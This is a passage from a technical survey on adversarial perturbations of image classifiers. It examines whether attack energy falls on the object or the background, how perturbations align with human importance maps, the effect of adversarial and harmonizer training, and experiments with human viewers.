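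The score of 0.38 is about two-thirds of the agreement between two ClickMe players and well above the 0.18 for unrelated images. The 0.18 is only a rough baseline, though, because it comes from comparing blurred maps of single players. A better baseline would be the average ClickMe map, which is roughly a blob in the centre, scored on each image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) ran this check on a related measure in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, and only 42 of 84 networks did better than the average map. They compared ClickMe maps with each network's input gradient, not with a finished attack, but the same centre bias applies. Linsley and colleagues give no such baseline for adversarial alignment, so it is unclear how many of their 283 networks match people's choice of parts better than the average map does.

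The type of network explains some of the −0.53 correlation. Many of the most accurate networks are transformers, which were significantly more tolerant than convolutional networks but significantly less well aligned. A correlation within each type would show whether accuracy itself goes with worse alignment, but Linsley and colleagues report only the overall figure.

Image size may also contribute to the 0.70. Each network received images at its own input resolution, which is 336 pixels wide for the version of EVA used and 224 for many older networks. If every value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm is 1.5 times as large at 336 pixels as at 224, because there are more values. Some of the newest networks' apparent tolerance could therefore come from their larger images. Image size would not affect alignment in the same way, since a correlation does not grow with the number of pixels.

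Three steps are very few for PGD, and a longer attack might find a smaller perturbation in a different place. To check, Linsley and colleagues ran the slower Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 of the networks, using 100 images. The two attacks ranked the networks similarly, with a correlation of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The ranking by alignment probably does not depend much on the short attack, though the individual scores may. They also say their results carry over to attacks under the max norm, but their evidence concerns only tolerance.

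The ClickMe maps limit how fine a match the correlation can detect. A patch of 14 pixels can cover an eye and part of the cheek, so a perturbation that follows the outline of the eye may score no better than one spread across that side of the face. Many pixels also have the same importance because nobody painted them or only two or three people played the image. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces this noise, so the maps are better suited to comparing networks than to judging a single perturbation.

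### Training a network on human maps

The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced, is a way of training a network to be sensitive to the parts that people find important. It adds a term to the ordinary training loss. Write g for the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image and φ for the human importance map. The loss is

L = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖₂ + classification loss + λ₂ · (sum of the squared parameters)

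The first term is built up in four operations:

- Pᵢ shrinks a map to level i of a pyramid, in which each level is a blurred and smaller copy of the one before. The network therefore has to match both the general area and the details.
- z shifts and rescales a map so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Otherwise, the network could reduce the loss just by making its gradients larger or smaller.
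- The plus sign keeps the values above zero and sets the others to zero, which restricts the comparison to the most important areas.
- The norm measures the remaining difference between the two maps, and the sum adds up the differences over all levels.

The weight λ₁ sets how much this term contributes to the loss. For training images without a ClickMe map, the network learns from the classification loss as usual.

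Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. They scored the match between gradients and human maps as a percentage of the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, which was 0.66. For a vision transformer, the score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (correlations of about 0.19 and 0.48), and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

Linsley and colleagues (2023) then attacked 14 harmonized networks. On average, the perturbations were significantly better aligned with the human maps than those of the best-aligned network without this training. In a photograph of a monkey, for instance, the attack distorted the face and left the rest of the picture alone. A harmonized ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had an average tolerance of 14.69, against 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but it was 14% more accurate. (Both averages are above 10, the stated upper limit of the budget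 search, so the budget and the tolerance are probably on different scales.)

The improved alignment follows partly from how the networks were trained. An attack under an L2 budget follows the input gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to match ClickMe maps. Comparing the perturbation with more ClickMe maps therefore mostly tests whether the training worked. The training did work on photographs the networks had not trained on, which is a real result, but this does not show that the networks recognise objects as people do.

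An experiment by Fel and colleagues provides more independent evidence, because it tests something the harmonizer's loss does not train for. They showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to say whether there was an animal. Networks did the same task without a time limit. As more of the picture appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary version needed more of the picture.

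### Two statements about adversarially trained networks

Linsley and colleagues (2023) include four adversarially trained networks in their survey, all ResNet-50s trained against max-norm attacks of different strengths. They make two remarks about these networks that are hard to reconcile. They write that the networks have "moderate adversarial alignment", which makes them a partial exception to the trade-off between tolerance and alignment. But they also write that attacks affect the context at least as much as the object in every network without harmonizer training, including the adversarially trained ones.

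Feng, Linsley and colleagues report more favourable results in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop version of the work. Adversarial training and harmonization both significantly increased the tolerance of networks and the alignment of their perturbations, but only harmonization also preserved ImageNet accuracy.

The change may be mainly in wording. Linsley and colleagues make the 2023 remark about context alongside a set of example pictures, and do not support it with a measurement that uses object masks. The 2025 claim is about a correlation and a change relative to other training. Both can be true of the same perturbations, just as the perturbation of the dog above has a correlation of 0.7 and a density ratio of 1. The "moderate" score from 2023 also points towards the later claim.

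The measurements may also have changed. Feng and colleagues describe their attack as a standard "minimum-norm" measure, which could mean the earlier binary search or a different algorithm. Their summary does not give the number of networks or images, so we cannot tell from it whether new data contributed to the change. Reporting the density ratio and the alignment for the same perturbations would resolve this.

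### Do perturbations change what people choose?

Linsley and colleagues argue that a large perturbation on the features people rely on would affect people as it affects the network, making the attack less useful, but they did not test this on people. Alignment also compares only locations, and a perturbation can lie in the right place without depicting anything, like the blue tint inside the dog's outline. To find out whether a perturbation means anything to people, researchers have to show it to them and see whether their answers move towards the attacker's chosen class.

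Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested adversarial images on 38 participants. They attacked ten networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another viewer. They also added a layer before each network that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. Participants saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were visible, with a max-norm budget of 32 brightness steps, four times the common 8. With unlimited time, people still generally gave the original class.

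A visible perturbation can cause errors just by spoiling the picture, so the experiment had a control in which Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its strength and texture but breaks its match with the image. The flipped version changed the answers of two networks that were not among the ten on at most 1.5% of images, while the normal version produced the target class on 57% to 89%. In people, the effect was smaller but in the same direction:

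| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a second test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups, although Elsayed and colleagues show the size of this bias only in a chart. Loss of picture quality alone cannot explain a preference for one wrong answer over the other. Obvious colour differences cannot explain it either, because the researchers had removed images with such differences, including dogs on large green lawns. They noticed that the attack weakened some edges, strengthened others and altered textures, but did not test which changes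 mattered.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give effect sizes for a brief-viewing experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the normal perturbation than with the flipped one (95% confidence interval). The researchers also point out that the control is weakened because a perturbation fitted to an image may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers something else. When people had unlimited time to view the cat and dog pictures, they still made more errors with the normal perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), so hidden details could explain some of the effect.

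Three further experiments avoided this problem and used much weaker perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a given class.

| Perturbations in the pair | Participants | Choices above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the photograph's own class; away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
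| Towards a different class; the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Towards one different class; towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most informative. A participant might be asked which of two versions of the same photograph looks more like a sheep, when one has been pushed towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair". Both versions have a perturbation fitted to the image, so spoiled details would not explain a preference for either. The bias appeared for every pair of classes and grew with the strength of the perturbation. People were also more biased on the images that had a stronger effect on a network not used in the attack.

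The effect is real but small. People would pick the target version 56% of the time if the perturbation decided 12% of their choices and they guessed on the rest. These perturbations also came from attacks on groups of networks. In an example from Elsayed and colleagues, the perturbation to a cat photograph looks less like a dog when the attack uses fewer networks or omits the blurring layer. The result therefore does not show that the smallest perturbation against a single network, which Linsley and colleagues measured, would influence anyone.

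People can also guess the label a network will give an image without seeing the object it names themselves. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone report that people could anticipate machine labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including television-like static, handwritten digits and photographs. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), however, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between images and people, and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and the answer options, agreement fell to nearly chance. Many of the images in this dispute were synthetic or had obvious changes, so the dispute has little bearing on the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, whose image pairs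 differed only in faint perturbations.

### Are human-like networks harder to fool?

If networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns people do not use, more human-like networks should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using scores from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with biological vision. Its neural tests compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual system, and its behavioural tests compare the network's answers and errors with people's. Its engineering tests mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images. Hoak and colleagues then measured each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at three max-norm budgets. The table shows how much of the variation in that accuracy each average score explains, as a percentage.

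| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

In an earlier version with 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues found slightly higher maximums of 13%, 7.1% and 27%. In both versions, how closely a network resembles people on average is a weak predictor of how well it resists attacks.

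Single tests correlated better with accuracy under attack. Networks with higher accuracy tended to respond to textures more like V2, an early area of the visual cortex, and to classify images by shape when the shape of one object was combined with the texture of another. These patterns are plausible, but 105 tests at three budgets give 315 correlations, and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

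This weak link does not contradict the survey of 283 networks, because none of the scores measures where a perturbation falls. Linsley and colleagues found that networks that needed larger perturbations tended to have worse adversarial alignment. A correlation across existing networks also cannot show the effect of training a network to be more human-like. The harmonizer increased both tolerance and alignment, and Shao, Ren and colleagues cite recent work in which training networks to match human brain responses made them more robust.

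Such gains depend on how thoroughly researchers attack the new networks. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks whose first layers imitate the visual cortex, because those layers alter or hide the gradients used to compute attacks. Earlier studies had reported that these networks were more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the attacks in those studies failed to find perturbations that existed.

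## Comparing normally trained and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network rely on patterns that small changes cannot erase. These patterns seem more likely to belong to the object than to the background, so one might expect attacks on an adversarially trained network to have more of their perturbation energy on the object.

No published study appears to have run the direct test, which is to attack normally and adversarially trained networks in the same way and compare the foreground shares or density ratios. Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared two attacks, not two kinds of training, and Linsley and colleagues scored their four adversarially trained networks against human importance maps instead of object masks. The evidence is therefore indirect. Input gradients and attribution maps mostly suggest a shift towards the object, while tests that alter the background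 suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on it more than normally trained ones do.

### Gradients on images with an irrelevant half

A one-step L2 attack follows the input gradient, so its foreground share is the share of the squared gradient that lies on the object. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared the gradients of normally and adversarially trained networks on BlockMNIST images. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, in one half and an uninformative pattern of lines in the other. The digit is at the top or bottom at random. Both kinds of network classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction.

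In the example images, the gradients of normally trained networks were strong on both the digit and the pattern, while those of networks trained against L2 attacks were strong only on the digit. In this artificial setting, adversarial training does move the energy of a one-step L2 attack onto the object.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which a gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they always put the digit at the top, and the gradients of normally trained networks then highlighted only the digit. So energy in the background does not necessarily mean that the network uses the background to classify the image.

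They also analysed a simpler case with ten input values and the signal at one of the first five positions. They proved that normal training of an extremely wide network can produce a gradient that is equally strong at all five positions and zero at the others. A one-step L2 attack would then put 20% of its energy on the actual signal, compared with 10% for an even spread. The density ratio would be 2.25, so the ratio can be well above 1 even when most of the energy misses the signal. In an experiment on the same data, the gradient of an adversarially trained network clearly picked out the actual signal.

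For ordinary images, Shah and colleagues measured how informative the pixels with large gradients are:

1. Rank each image's pixels by the size of the trained network's gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

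For normally trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the difference was positive and grew with the training budget. This experiment used no object masks, so the useful pixels may include background, such as the blue sky behind a plane. BlockMNIST has a known background, but that background is useless for classification. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens to the energy on a background that helps to predict the class.

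### Attribution ratios

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, did use object masks, which they drew by hand for 1,200 photographs from STL-10, a ten-class collection of images 96 pixels wide. They chose 40 images per class at each of three levels of network confidence. For three network designs, they compared normal training, using the Adam optimiser, with adversarial training, using PGD. They measured an attribution ratio, which is the density ratio with attribution in place of perturbation strength.

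The ratio was higher after adversarial training for five of the six attribution methods, but not for guided backpropagation. In four example images, the largest change was that background pixels received less attribution. For three methods, the ratio in adversarially trained networks also rose significantly with confidence. Santos and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks give more importance to the object.

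Attribution differs from attack energy. One of their methods multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black background gets no attribution however sensitive the network is to changes there, even though an attacker could brighten it. Their saliency method comes closer because it uses the absolute gradient of the class score. Its ratio should resemble the density ratio of a one-step L2 attack, although an attack normally follows the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. The saliency result is therefore the best evidence from photographs that adversarial training shifts attack energy towards the object, but it does not show where the energy of a full attack ends up after many steps.

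### Tests that change the background

A network's accuracy gives a different picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded how often networks still gave the right answer. They used their RIVAL10 collection of ImageNet photographs, which has object masks and ten classes. With a_fg for the accuracy under foreground noise, a_bg for the accuracy under background noise and ā for the average of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

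RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The numerator is the gap between the two accuracies, and the denominator is the largest gap possible at their average of 70%. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes the measure fairer to networks that tolerate noise better overall.

ResNets trained against L2 attacks had the lowest average RFS of all the groups tested, much lower than normally trained ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, likewise found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, patterns that tend to accompany a class but aren't part of it, such as water behind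 ships.

Santos and colleagues object that the RIVAL10 study gives no uncertainty estimates and seems to have tested few settings for adversarially trained ResNets. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because Moayeri, Pope and colleagues did vary the training budget and found that it made little difference to RFS. They also applied Grad-CAM, an attribution method that builds a heat map from a network's internal activations. The average overlap between heat map and object was similar across networks, despite the large differences in RFS. Attribution maps and noise tests can therefore give different results for the same networks, so the conflict with Santos and colleagues may come from the measures rather than from an error in either study.

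Noise and grey areas make a photograph look unnatural, which could hurt some networks more than others regardless of what the background shows. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, reduced this problem by using ImageNet-9, which places objects in front of other real backgrounds. One version of the test set takes the background from another image of the same class, and a second takes it from a random image. The background gap is the accuracy on the same-class version minus the accuracy on the random version. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the gap mainly reflects the loss of the usual link between object and background.

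The researchers tested 20 adversarially trained networks of two designs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), using two norms and five budgets per norm, along with a normally trained network of each design. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks had larger accuracy gaps than the normally trained networks, as did five of the ten trained against max-norm attacks. Because adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, the researchers also divided the gap by the accuracy on the same-class version. This relative drop was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained ResNet-50.

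The L2 result is fairly convincing because the gap also grew almost steadily with the training budget. The evidence for the max norm is much weaker, at five out of ten. Each design had only one normally trained network, so an unusually good or bad baseline would affect ten comparisons.

Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gave a similar result. In its training set, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their type. When this link was broken, all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten max-norm ones lost more accuracy than the normal baseline did.

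*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) uses masks to remove the background before classification, and reports that adversarially trained classifiers became over 20% more robust on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Background pixels therefore still seem to help an attacker after adversarial training. But the masks also leave the attacker fewer pixels to change, so the gain may not come entirely from removing misleading scenery.

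### When the norm favours background cues

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain their results with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of input features. The core features determine the answer, while the spurious features are only correlated with them. For weights θ, let σ be the standard deviation of the prediction error. If the data are Gaussian, the average squared error under the worst attack with budget ε is

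L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The norm q is the dual of the attack norm p, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Adversarial training therefore penalises the size of the weights, and the attack norm determines how it measures that size.

To see why this matters, suppose an object feature and a background feature always have the same value. The model makes the same predictions on unmodified data whether it puts a weight of 1 on the object feature or 0.5 on each. In the last column, the background feature is three times as large, so it needs a weight of only 1/3.

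| Attack norm in training | Size that training penalises | Object feature only | Split evenly | Larger background feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Max norm | sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under L1 and L2 training, spreading the weight over additional features helps, even if they are spurious, because the attacker then has to divide the budget among them. Spreading doesn't help against a max-norm attacker, which can change every feature by the full budget. Max-norm training increases spurious reliance only when the spurious features are larger in scale than the core ones, because the same budget then disturbs them less. Simulations with two core and three spurious features followed this pattern.

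The researchers measured spurious reliance as the share of the squared weights on spurious features. This is also the share of an L2 attack's energy that falls on those features, by the earlier linear derivation for the foreground share. If the spurious features are the background, L2 adversarial training therefore moves attack energy off the object, the opposite of what happened on BlockMNIST. The two results are compatible because the background features here help with prediction, unlike the pattern in BlockMNIST.

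The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, which Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi acknowledge is often untrue in practice. In an experiment, they also gave CIFAR-10 photographs a faint red or green tint that was correlated with the class. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images kept the same tints. A spurious cue can therefore make a network harder to fool. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) extends the linear approach to classifiers trained on already perturbed data, and again treats the L2 and max norms separately.

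### Weak cues and strong cues

Another linear model suggests how attack energy could shift towards the object while a network still depends on the background. None of these studies has tested this interpretation.

In a simple example, each image contains one object cue with an average signal of 1.0, one strong background cue of 0.8 and 100 weak cues of 0.1. The strong background cue might be blue sky behind planes, and the weak ones faint textures. The signals are positive for one class and negative for the other, and each cue has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate linear classifier gives each cue a weight proportional to its average signal.

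An attacker who can change every cue by up to 0.2 can reduce the object cue from 1.0 to 0.8 and the strong background cue from 0.8 to 0.6, which leaves both useful. The same change takes a weak cue from 0.1 to −0.1, so it points to the wrong class. The best weights under attack are therefore 0.8 for the object cue, 0.6 for the strong background cue and zero for every weak cue. This resembles Elimadi's artificial model, in which adversarial training discarded exactly the weak features.

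The effect of the change depends on where the weak cues are. The table gives the foreground share of an L2 attack on each classifier and the classifier's accuracy without an attack.

| Training and position of weak cues | Foreground share | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, other class's background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, weak cues in the background | 38% | 95% | 35% |
| Normal, weak cues on the object | 76% | 95% | 80% |
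| Adversarial, either position | 64% | 90% | 63% |

If the weak cues are in the background, adversarial training raises the foreground share from 38% to 64% by removing the diffuse background energy. The strong background cue remains, and its weight relative to the object cue falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. Accuracy still drops by 27 percentage points when the background comes from the other class. An attribution ratio would therefore improve clearly even though a background test would still show heavy reliance on the background.

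This version does not explain why adversarial training would widen the background gap, since the normally trained classifier loses 60 points. If the weak cues are on the object, the gap does grow, from 15 to 27 points, but the foreground share falls. Photographs probably have weak cues on both the object and the background, and the balance may differ between datasets. The model also applies only to max-norm training. Under an L2 budget, the best weights in this example keep the same proportions as in normal training, so explaining the stronger L2 results requires Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi's account, which relies on correlated features.

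In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) observed that on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while normally trained networks were confident about more varied images. This would fit the model, because a plain background offers few weak cues, so a network that ignores such cues loses little there. But a plain blue background could also be a strong cue for planes, and Seguin and colleagues made the observation by looking at pictures, not by using masks.

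Researchers could test the model by measuring the L2 foreground share and the background gap for the same pairs of networks, along with how much of the background energy falls in the most strongly perturbed 5% of background pixels. If the model is right, max-norm training should reduce the total background share but concentrate what remains in fewer pixels. The remaining energy should also be greater on images with a typical background for their class, such as a ship on water, than on images with an unusual one. If adversarial training instead reduces background energy evenly and the background gap shrinks with it, no strong cue would have survived for the model to explain.

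### Training that steers networks towards the object

If adversarial training alone can leave a network dependent on the background, it may help to also train the network to rely on chosen regions of the image. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss. The first penalises changes in the prediction and in the Grad-CAM map under a PGD attack. The second pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a guide map. The third penalises inconsistent predictions and maps when the method blends two images of the same class.

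The guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph. Chen and colleagues chose it to avoid having to produce object masks, and argue that contrast and brightness often correspond to the object. But bright pixels get high target values, so for a black dog on snow, the guide would direct the network to the snow.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight small datasets, using a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. On images from Caltech101, accuracy under attack was 98.23%, compared with 77.43% for the next-best method. On LabelMe it was 55.66%, compared with 7.31%. But the main comparison doesn't include a network trained with PGD alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the guide. They do report that removing any of the added terms reduced either robustness or explanation quality.

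Their measures of explanation quality do not use object masks either. Comprehensiveness is the drop in predicted probability after removing the region the map highlights (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only that region (lower is better). For one wildlife camera, comprehensiveness improved from 54.50 with normal training to 86.47 with adversarial training, but sufficiency worsened from 26.32 to 51.28. A network that relied on the background could do well on both measures if its map correctly highlighted the background.

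*Generalist++* (2025) uses meta-learning to reduce the trade-off between accuracy on unmodified images and accuracy under attack. It presents Grad-CAM maps as evidence that its networks focus on the object. In one example, a network trained with another adversarial method classifies a plane as a bird, and its map highlights the blue sky. This looks like a strong background cue that remained after adversarial training. But all the examples are images that the rival methods misclassified and the new method classified correctly, so they cannot show how often either kind of network relies on the background.

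Singla, Moayeri and Feizi train networks to rely on the core regions of images without adversarial training. They either add noise outside those regions in the training images or penalise the gradient there, and report a 12% improvement in core accuracy, which is accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core regions. Penalising the background gradient directly lowers the background energy of a one-step L2 attack. A high foreground share in such a network would therefore mostly confirm that the penalty worked, and the same is true of good alignment in the harmonized networks. *Top-GAP* (2024) instead builds assumptions about object size into the network, and reports robustness on CIFAR-10 close to that of adversarially trained networks.

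These methods would be more informative if researchers reported an L2 density ratio with real object masks for three networks of the same design: one trained normally, one with PGD alone, and one with PGD and the guide. The difference between the last two would show what the guide adds.

### Matching the networks and the attacks

A fair comparison needs the same architecture, training images and input resolution for both networks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared each adversarially trained ResNet with a normally trained one with the same architecture. Several training runs per condition would also show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.

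Researchers should measure the energy with the same attack norm on both networks, preferably L2, because a max-norm sign attack gives nearly the same foreground share for any network. Adversarial training with L2 and with max-norm had different effects on background reliance, so researchers should report networks trained under each norm separately, even though they attack all of them with L2.

The budget is harder to match. Seguin and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 classified 94.5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their adversarially trained one classified 74.0% correctly. The same attack reduced these accuracies to zero and 41.5%. It therefore succeeded on every image that the normally trained network had classified correctly, but on only 44% of those that the adversarially trained network had. If researchers average over successful attacks only, they compare the networks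 on different sets of images. They should use images that both networks classify correctly and include failed attacks in the average.

Two ways of matching are reasonable, and they answer different questions:

- **Equal size.** Both perturbations have the same L2 norm. This shows where each network is most sensitive at a given distance from the image, but the normally trained network may change its answer long before the attack has used up its budget.
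- **Equal success.** Each budget is just large enough to fool the network on a chosen fraction of images, such as half. This compares perturbations that do the same job, but those for the adversarially trained network will usually be larger and will more often run into the limits of black and white.

For a linear classifier, both methods give the same foreground share, because the share does not depend on the budget unless clipping interferes. If the methods give different shares for a deep network, the division between object and background changes with the size of the perturbation, which testing a single budget would not reveal. A researcher could also match budgets by how visible the perturbations are. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey that could serve as a model, in which 330 people judged whether images perturbed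 at various budgets had been altered.

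## Testing which region's perturbation changes the prediction

As the linear example showed for the max norm, the part of a perturbation with the most energy is not necessarily the part that changes the prediction most. To find out which part has the most effect on a deep network's prediction, researchers can split an existing perturbation and test the pieces separately, or compute a new attack on each region.

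### Cutting and confining

In a cutting test, the researcher attacks the whole image and then multiplies the perturbation by the object mask, which sets every change outside the object to zero. Multiplying by the inverse mask instead keeps only the background part. The researcher adds each part to a clean copy of the image and checks the prediction. In a confined attack, the algorithm can change only one region from the start and can use the whole perturbation budget there.

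Cutting a whole-image perturbation into object and background parts shows how much each part contributes to that perturbation's effect. Finding out whether changes to one region could fool the network at all requires an attack confined to that region. The whole-image attack was not designed to make its background part work alone, so a weak background part does not mean that background attacks are weak.

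The linear example had 40 object pixels with weight 2 and 60 background pixels with weight 1. The table gives the change in score as a percentage of the change produced by a whole-image attack with the same budget.

| Budget and test | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|
| L2, cut | 73% | 27% |
| L2, confined | 85% | 52% |
| Max norm, cut or confined | 57% | 43% |

Suppose the prediction changes once the score has moved half as far as the whole-image attack moves it. Under the L2 budget, the background part of the whole-image perturbation then fails to change the prediction, but an attack confined to the background succeeds on the same classifier. If the prediction changes only at 60%, neither region is enough under the max norm, although each supplies about half of the effect. Testing several budgets guards against missing these contributions.

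The max norm limits each value separately, so an attack confined to one region can't make larger changes there by leaving the other region alone. In a deep network, cutting a full perturbation down to one region still gives the same result as confining the attack to that region from the start, provided it is a one-step sign attack, because the attacker computes the gradient only once, on the clean image. With more steps the results can differ, because each new gradient in the full attack depends on the changes already made in both regions.

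### Cutting finished perturbations

Luo and colleagues ran an early test on three ImageNet networks, using annotators' boxes to split each perturbation into the parts inside and outside the box. For AlexNet, the inside part of the L-BFGS perturbation lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation did. Accuracy stayed about 40 percentage points higher with only the outside part, even when the perturbation was too weak to see. The other two networks and the sign perturbation showed the same pattern.

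They thought effective background perturbations might also exist, but that attack algorithms might find perturbations on the object more easily. They preferred the explanation that a network responds almost linearly to small changes where it recognises an object, but perhaps not elsewhere. Most units in these networks pass on positive signals unchanged and output zero otherwise, so a small change has a proportional effect only through units that are already active. But they did not attack the background separately, so their test could not rule out the first explanation.

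Menn and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds using outlines from ImageNet-S instead of boxes. They took 200 images from 20 ImageNet classes and averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for each image. To give every pixel the same strength, they kept only the sign of each value and set its size to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. They tested the object and background parts on four networks that were not among the 270.

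| Perturbation added | Average accuracy of the four networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Background part | 60.6–69.0% |
| Object part | 32.2–37.0% |
| Whole perturbation (iterated sign attack) | 13.2% |

The object part of the perturbation lowered the networks' accuracy by 45 to 50 percentage points, and the background part lowered it by 13 to 21. These ranges cover three attacks: the iterated sign attack, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes. The object part had the larger effect even though the objects had only 0.83 times the area of the background. Since every value had the same strength, the object part had 0.83/1.83, or about 45%, of the energy. A density ratio would not have shown this difference in effect, because it was 1 by design.

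Menn and colleagues had added random noise to copies of each image before attacking them, so they repeated the test without it. At a strength of 0.02, accuracy was similar to before, at 32.9–39.2% with the object part and 65.0–69.8% with the background part. They then raised the strength in steps to 0.1, or about 25/255. Accuracy with the object part fell to 11.3%, but with the background part it levelled off between 61.4% and 66.9%.

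In a linear classifier, making the background part five times as strong would make its effect five times as large. The levelling off seen here fits the idea that networks respond linearly mainly where they recognise an object, but the averaging could also be responsible. If the 270 networks' perturbations are similar on the object but differ on the background, the background changes mostly cancel out in the average. Keeping only the signs then scales up whatever is left to full strength, even though it may be little better than random noise. Measuring the density ratio of the averaged perturbations before the sign step would show whether this happened.

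Menn and colleagues call the part of the perturbation that lies over the object its "human-identifiable features", since people recognise things mainly by what lies inside the outline. By this definition, even a faint blue tint inside a dog's outline would count. The test is good evidence that these perturbations work mainly through the object, but it does not show that a person could recognise what the perturbations contain.

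### Attacks confined to one region

The *Top-GAP* experiments gave a very different result. Many image networks calculate a final map of features and average it over all locations, so a corner counts as much as the centre. Top-GAP changes the network to produce a more detailed map for each class and averages only the k highest values in each map, where k reflects the object's likely size. During training, a penalty pushes the other values towards zero.

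To check whether this made the background matter less, the researchers used CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with object masks. They ran a one-step sign attack that changed every pixel in either the bird or the background by one brightness step. Their "attack distance" is the success rate on the bird minus the success rate on the background, where the success rate is 1 minus the network's accuracy under attack.

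| Network | Attack distance, standard network | Attack distance, Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
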